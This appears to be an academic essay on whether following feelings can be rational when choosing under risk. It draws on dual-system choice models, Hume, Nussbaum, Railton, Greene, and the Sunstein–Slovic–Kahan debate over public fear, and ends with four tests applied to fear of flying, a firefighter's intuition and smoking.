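Suter and colleagues compared prospect theory with a two-system model that Mukherjee published in 2010. In Mukherjee's model, the value of an option is a weighted average of its expected value and an affective value that ignores the probabilities. As one would expect, the affective value had more weight in choices about side effects (0.44) than in choices about money (0.20). But prospect theory fit both kinds of choice better, with the same number of adjustable parameters (four). On a measure of misfit where guessing scores 61, Mukherjee's model scored 49 for both, while prospect theory scored about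 44 for side effects and 25 for money. Mukherjee's model also did not reduce the number of students whose choices no rule described. These results count against one way of combining two systems, and the study did not vary how distracted the students were.

Response times could provide another test. If overruling a feeling takes effort, people should be slowest when they act against a strong one. *The BCD of response time analysis in experimental economics* discusses this idea. But people also take longer over any choice between nearly equal options, and Diederich warns against reading a slow answer as a deliberate one. In her model, evidence for and against each option builds up until it reaches a threshold. In one version, the evidence comes first from affect and later from deliberation. People in a hurry set a lower threshold, so they make more of their choices while the evidence is still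 coming from affect. The model predicts both choices and response times, so researchers can reject it for getting the times wrong even when it gets the choices right.

Masatlioglu and Vu (2025), in *Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking*, assume that one system makes each choice, instead of adding the two systems' values together. With probability α, deliberation picks the best option. Otherwise, intuition picks each option with probability proportional to its appeal. Suppose that α is 0.7, that the traveller's deliberation favours flying, and that driving appeals to his intuition three times as much as flying does. He will fly with probability 0.7 + 0.3 × ¼, or about 78 per cent. If a coach service opens, his intuition will pick flying less often, but the probability that he flies will not fall below 70 per cent while deliberation still favours flying. Masatlioglu and Vu prove that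 researchers can recover α from choices among two and three options, and their model fitted data on choices between earlier and later rewards better than several standard models did.

None of this requires feelings. Masatlioglu and Vu allow an option's intuitive appeal to reflect familiarity or how much it stands out, and they note that the same formula describes someone who remembers the best option with probability α and otherwise chooses at random. To show that affect is the second system, researchers would have to measure affect independently and find that it predicts the intuitive choices. Philips took a step toward this in doctoral research by recording bodily responses, and concluded that differences in arousal may cause the gap between emotional choices and matching choices about money.

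## When it is rational to be guided by feeling

Many writers have held that people who let their feelings decide for them are not choosing rationally. Kahan, in *Two Conceptions of Emotion in Risk Regulation*, quotes James Madison, who wanted a senate partly because a people "stimulated by some irregular passion" may call for measures that they later regret. The view rests on a short argument:

1. People choose rationally only if they weigh the reasons for and against their options.
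2. People who follow their feelings skip the weighing.
3. Therefore, people who follow their feelings do not choose rationally.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. Zajonc seems to have accepted both, at least for many everyday decisions. He wrote that we sometimes "delude ourselves that we proceed in a rational manner" when we have chosen what we liked. But he was describing how people choose and did not ask whether liking could be a rational basis for a choice.

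### Must a rational choice involve weighing?

The consistency conditions of expected utility theory concern only the pattern of a person's preferences and do not require her to weigh reasons. For example, someone who prefers Camembert to Brie and Brie to Cheddar must also prefer Camembert to Cheddar. Her preferences can meet this condition whether she compared the cheeses point by point or simply had Camembert more often as a child. Sunstein observes in *Probability Neglect* (2002) that analysts of risk do not generally ask, or care, whether a person's attitude to risk comes from emotion.

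Rational choices must be consistent, as an example of Sunstein's shows. A woman might pay $100 to remove a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing $900. Her average loss is only 90 cents, but the $900 may be her rent. Suppose, though, that $100 is the most she would pay to remove that risk, and also the most she would pay to remove a 1 in 100,000 chance of the same loss. The first price implies that losing $900 would hurt her 1,000 times as much as losing $100, and the second implies that it would hurt 100,000 times as much. Both can be true only if neither loss hurts her at all. Her prices are inconsistent whether she set them in a panic or after careful calculation. Someone who counts regret among her outcomes can also calculate correctly and still rank three lottery tickets in a circle, preferring the first to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first.

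It is fair to object that expected utility is an incomplete account of rationality because it requires only consistency. A man who always prefers the dentist who hurts him more is consistent, but a rational person also needs reasons. This objection does not show that rational people must weigh their reasons, however, because people can have reasons without weighing them. A driver who brakes for a child has an excellent reason to brake and does so without weighing it.

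People also cannot weigh everything. A couple who compare a larger kitchen with a longer commute must already care about each to some degree. If it were rational to care about either only after weighing further reasons, they would never finish. Railton (2017), in *Moral Learning*, traces a similar regress to David Hume, who thought that reasoning has to rely on dispositions that work without it. So any weighing must start from something the person did not reach by weighing, and a liking is an obvious candidate.

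Weighing the options also takes time that the decision may not justify. Sunstein himself says that for an individual to disregard very small risks is "far from irrational". But Zajonc argued that when one option looks far better than the rest, it is even more important to examine the others closely, because one of them may have a hidden advantage that outweighs everything else. That effort makes sense when buying a house, but not when buying jam.

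### Can a fear be mistaken?

Hume thought that reason has no authority over feelings. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* he argued that a passion does not represent anything, so it can be neither true nor false and cannot properly be called unreasonable. People go wrong only in the beliefs that accompany a passion, as when they fear something that does not exist or choose means that will not get them what they want. A traveller who is afraid of flying because he thinks an airliner crashes every week is mistaken about crashes, but on Hume's view he would be making no mistake if he knew the odds and was still afraid, even if he drove instead of flying.

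Other philosophers believe that fear itself can fit or fail to fit its object. Kahan relies on Martha Nussbaum, who calls emotions "judgments of value". On her account, fear is accurate when something threatens a person's own wellbeing or that of someone she cares about. A person who feels no fear when there is such a threat, or feels fear when there is none, has misjudged her situation.

Hume's view does not easily explain why a woman who is terrified of a spider behind glass would call her fear silly, since she has no false belief to correct. Hume could answer that the fear conflicts with her wish to be calm. But she would also want to be calm if a tiger were loose in the room, and she would not call that fear silly. Nussbaum's view has a different problem, because it implies that the woman judges the spider both safe and dangerous. Lazarus explained phobias in the same way, and the explanation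 is just as hard to test here. Deciding when to trust a fear requires only the weaker claim that a fear can be out of proportion to a danger, much as a smoke alarm can be too sensitive without believing anything.

Whether a fear fits the danger is also separate from whether it helps. A climber on a narrow ledge has good reason to be afraid, but he will climb better without the fear.

### Feeling as a product of learning

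People who follow their feelings may be relying on earlier weighing that those feelings sum up. Railton (2014), in *The affective dog and its rational tale*, argued this against psychologists who had traced moral intuitions to "fast" and "automatic" responses. He described affect as a flexible learning system that builds and keeps revising a picture of what is good and bad in a person's surroundings. Greene (2017), in *The rat-a-gorical imperative*, retells Railton's main example, a fictional lawyer defending a client in a murder trial. Her evidence is very strong, but she senses that she is not reaching the jury. The feeling grows until she drops her usual detached manner, speaks from the heart and wins. Years of experience had taught her to respond to something she could not at first identify.

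In his later paper, Railton offers evidence from animals. When a rat reaches a fork in a maze it has explored, activity in the brain cells that map the maze runs briefly ahead down the alternative paths, as if the rat were trying them out. Recordings from single neurons in monkeys and other foraging mammals suggest that the brain tracks risk and reward separately, then combines them to compare options. People who play simulated foraging games choose nearly as well as possible. If a person's feeling that one option is better sums up a comparison like this, he has weighed the options without being aware of it.

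Railton's inference from neurons to feelings needs more support, since an animal may not feel a signal that combines risk and reward. The evidence is also strongest where the learner can find out how its choices turn out. Railton counts this in his favour, pointing out that many of the best-known errors in judging probability come from experiments with word problems, and that some of them disappear when people can learn from experience. The prices that people named for avoiding an electric shock also came from a written question, so they may exaggerate how badly people handle familiar risks. But a nervous traveller is in much the same position as someone answering a written question, because he knows about plane crashes almost entirely from what others have told him.

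Greene agrees with Railton that learning produces intuitions, and says the two of them differ mainly in emphasis. He distinguishes two ways of learning. An animal can build an internal model of what leads to what, or it can attach a good or bad feeling to an action that has turned out well or badly. The second method is quick and takes little computation, but the feeling can outlast the reason for it. Under some conditions, rats trained to press a lever for food while hungry have pressed it again after being fed until they wanted no more.

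Greene argues that feelings are reliable only if the learner has had cases that represent the ones she will meet later, and feedback that agrees with what she values. Someone who learned to fish in the Caribbean might manage well in the Mediterranean but badly on a frozen lake. To show how feedback can mislead, Greene imagines a rat whose favourite food contains a slow poison it cannot detect. The rat learns from every meal that the food is good, so more experience makes things worse. He also cites a 2009 paper by Daniel Kahneman, who studied errors of intuition, and Gary Klein, who studied skilled judgement. They agreed that the quality of an intuition depends on how predictable the environment is and whether the person has had the chance to learn its regularities.

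People have almost no chance to learn from flying how dangerous it is. At one death per 91 million 1,000-mile trips, someone who takes fifty such trips a year for forty years has about a 1 in 45,000 chance of dying in a crash. On an airline ten times as dangerous, her chance would be about 1 in 4,500. Almost all such passengers would go forty years without a crash on either airline, so turbulence and news reports will shape their feelings more than the true danger does. A person who refuses to fly does not even have the uneventful flights that might calm her.

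### The dispute over public fear

Governments have to decide how to respond to citizens' fears, whether or not those fears are proportionate to the dangers. Sunstein, who named probability neglect, warns that governments that act on fears that don't reflect probability will spend heavily on remote dangers. In *The Laws of Fear*, a review of Slovic's work, Sunstein (2001) had already concluded that sensible law will follow the statistical evidence rather than ordinary people.

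Sunstein tested his claim on 83 law students in Chicago. He asked them how much they would pay to eliminate a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water, and told some of them that the cancer was gruesome and intensely painful. The table gives the average amounts.

| Risk of cancer | Plain description | Gruesome description |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $71 | $133 |
| 1 in 100,000 | $194 | $241 |

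On the standard account, students should pay about ten times as much to remove a risk that is ten times as large. Sunstein emphasises that the amount they would pay for the larger risk was 173 per cent higher with the plain description and only 81 per cent higher with the gruesome one, though the difference was not statistically significant. In dollars, however, the increases were similar, at $123 and $108 respectively. The gruesome description seems to have added a roughly fixed sum to what students would pay, without making them much less attentive to the odds.

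The plain description also produced answers far from the tenfold rise. Sunstein accepts that people respond weakly to differences between small probabilities even when no emotion is involved. Kunreuther and others found that people would pay about the same insurance premium against risks of 1 in 100,000, 1 in a million and 1 in 10 million. Neglecting probability can also make people careless. In another study, 90 per cent of people said they would not wear a seat belt when told that the chance of being killed was 0.00000025 per trip, or 1 in 4 million. But someone who makes two trips a day for 55 years makes about 40,000 trips, and her chance of dying on one of them is about 1 in 100.

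Slovic sees more sense in public fear than Sunstein does. In Slovic's view, experts mostly count deaths, while other people also care whether a risk is voluntary, controllable and fairly distributed, and how much people dread it. Sunstein agrees that such things matter, and that a government should worry more about a risk that is concentrated among the poor. But he doubts that these concerns explain most of the disagreement between experts and the public about sharks, nuclear power or terrorism.

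Some simple algebra helps to separate the two positions. Suppose that a dreaded death counts k times as much as an ordinary one, and that avoiding an ordinary death is worth v. Removing a probability p of a dreaded death is then worth

k × p × v

However much worse dread makes an outcome, its expected harm is still ten times as large when its probability is ten times as large. So dread could explain why people in studies by Sandman and others were more alarmed by nuclear waste than by radon, a natural radioactive gas, when the risk was identical. But it could not explain why people responded to nuclear waste in the same way whether the risk was 1 in 100,000 or 1 in a million.

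Kahan's account could explain both. He thinks that people often judge what it would say about their society to tolerate a danger, and that their emotions enable them to perceive which position fits their values. If so, the value of removing a risk has another term:

a + k × p × v

The importance of taking a stand does not depend on the odds. A family that discovers a company has dumped waste beside its well has been wronged, however small the chance of cancer. Kahan reports that egalitarians tend to fear nuclear power and pollution, while individualists dismiss those dangers and worry that gun control will leave law-abiding people defenceless. In one survey, 87 per cent of those who opposed more gun control agreed that it would be wrong to stop law-abiding citizens from owning guns for self-protection even if gun control greatly reduced crime. Their position does not depend on the odds, so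 it is not a misjudgment of them.

The arsenic results have the same form, with a fixed sum that roughly doubled when people read the gruesome description. That description made the disease more horrible but had nothing in it about who was to blame or what society stood for. The fixed sum here therefore looks more like the fear of a mental picture that Sunstein describes than the expression of values that Kahan describes.

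Kahan, Slovic and others used nanotechnology to try to test whether affect is a shortcut for people who lack information or a way of perceiving. About 80 per cent of their participants had heard little or nothing about nanotechnology, yet nearly 90 per cent had an opinion on whether its risks outweighed its benefits. If affect is a shortcut for people who lack information, it should matter less to those who know more. Instead, it mattered more, both among people who already knew something about nanotechnology and among those who were given information before being asked. Kahan says the study is not conclusive. The result could also arise because people who know nothing about a subject answer somewhat randomly, which weakens any correlation, including the one between feeling and judgement. People may also use new information to defend the feeling they started with, in which case the result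 would not show that feeling is a way of perceiving.

In *Cultural Evaluations of Risk*, Kahan and Slovic (2006) argue that a government genuinely committed to democracy cannot simply dismiss public views of risk as the result of limited reasoning. They were defending *Fear of Democracy*, a review of a book by Sunstein. The review argued that cultural values explain conflicts over risk better than irrationality does. Their case is strong where people disagree about values. A woman may oppose nuclear power because she thinks it wrong to leave dangerous waste to later generations, and no count of deaths can refute that view. But if she says the local reactor will probably kill her neighbours, her claim is true or false regardless of her values.

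Kahan does not think that every emotional judgement deserves respect. He discusses patients who fear catching HIV from a surgeon but calmly accept many larger risks of surgery. Their fear may express contempt for people they associate with AIDS, and he asks whether the law should honour it. Sunstein grants that even a mistaken fear is a real harm, because it is unpleasant and leads to wasteful precautions. If reassurance fails, he thinks a government may be justified in regulating a tiny risk, provided the benefits, including reduced fear, justify the cost.

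### Four tests

These arguments suggest four tests that a person could apply to a feeling before acting on it: whether the option itself causes the feeling, whether the feeling grows with the probability and size of the possible outcomes, whether the person learned it from relevant feedback, and whether they endorse it on reflection.

Unease left over from a quarrel is a poor guide to whether to buy a house, because it has nothing to do with the house. Few strong feelings track size well, since people feel only a little more about 670 deaths than about 570. Ware, in *Emotions in the Evaluation of Legal Risk*, questions whether feelings should track probability at all and proposes a modal account of risk. On accounts of this kind, a danger is greater the more easily it could have happened, even if it rarely does. That may describe what people fear when a stranger leaves a loaded gun on a table.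 But someone choosing between two ways of reaching a city needs to know how often each kills people.

The table applies the tests to a traveller's fear of flying, an experienced fire officer's unease at a door, and a young smoker's attraction to cigarettes.

| | Fear of flying | Fire officer's unease | Appeal of smoking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comes from the option? | Yes | Yes | Partly, as advertisers supply some of it |
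| Tracks probability and size? | No, driving is far more dangerous | Roughly | No, the worst harm is decades away |
| Trained by relevant feedback? | No, crashes are too rare | Largely | No, the pleasure comes at once and the illness late |
| Endorsed on reflection? | Often not | Usually | Usually not, in later life |

Suppose a fire officer who has attended hundreds of fires stops her crew at a closed door because something feels wrong. Only afterwards does she realise that smoke was being sucked back underneath it, which can mean that the fire inside is short of air and may explode when someone opens the door. Fires follow physical laws and she has seen how many of them developed, so she meets Kahneman and Klein's conditions for trusting intuition fairly well. Her training has a gap, because when she pulls a crew out she may never learn whether the danger was real. But she does not need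 to be right very often. If losing the crew would be 10,000 times as bad as losing the house, she should pull them out whenever the chance of an explosion is above 1 in 10,000.

A traveller who drives because he is afraid of flying is far more likely to die on the way than if he had flown. Sunstein and Zeckhauser's *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities* gives this choice as an example of an overreaction that increases risk. Still, one 1,000-mile drive adds only about a 1 in 145,000 chance of death. If the traveller values his safety at $10 million per death avoided, avoiding that extra risk is worth $69 to him. He might well pay $69 to escape hours of terror, though he would also have to count the motel and the two days. Sunstein describes people who accept that flying is safe and still refuse to fly, partly to avoid the anxiety. Such a person can be choosing sensibly given his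 fear, even though the fear is a bad guide to the danger. If he has many journeys ahead of him, treating the fear may be better still. A government would weigh the choice differently, because if a million people made it, about seven more of them would die.

Smoking resembles Greene's poisoned food because each cigarette is pleasant right away, while the harm may take thirty years to appear. Slovic and colleagues report in their chapter on the affect heuristic that over 85 per cent of adult smokers said they would not start again if they had the choice. Ignorance of the risk may not be the main reason they began. Kahan cites the economist Kip Viscusi, who found that people know smoking is quite risky. A young person can know about the risk without having any feeling about it.

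### When the tests conflict

The officer might fail the test of endorsement if she had to state her reasons, because at the door she had none. A more sensible test is whether she would rely on the feeling after considering how she came by it. She can say that her hunches have usually been right, which is a reason to trust this one even if she can't cite anything about the smoke. Demanding more than that can make judgments worse, as it did for the students who wrote down why they liked a jam.

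A person can also endorse a feeling that does not track probability. Someone may know that a waste site is almost harmless and still want it removed because nobody asked the people who live beside it. Which test should prevail depends on how she uses the feeling. If she uses it to estimate how many people will fall ill, her endorsement adds no information, and the tests of tracking and feedback should decide. Endorsement counts for more when she uses the feeling to judge whether the company treated her neighbours fairly, because the odds of illness have little bearing on that. Many public disputes about risk are hard to resolve because people use the same feeling for both judgments and seldom say which one they are making.

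Approving of a feeling on reflection is a poor test of whether to trust it when a community has trained both the feeling and the reflection. Greene makes a similar point about moral disputes between groups, where each side's upbringing may have reinforced its own view. A man whose neighbours have always praised him for distrusting foreigners will feel the distrust, reflect on it and approve of it. He has had plenty of feedback, but from his neighbours rather than from dealings with foreigners.

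People's considered opinions also change with time. Someone who starts smoking at 17 may sincerely endorse the choice, and Kahan quotes a sociologist who thought that some smokers value the "authenticity of impulse and risk". At 50 the same person may wish he had never started. The survey recorded only the later opinion, from people who had already had much of the pleasure and were now facing the harm, so it does not alone show that the later opinion is right. A better reason to prefer it is that at 50 he knows what it is like to crave cigarettes and try to quit, which he could hardly have imagined at 17.
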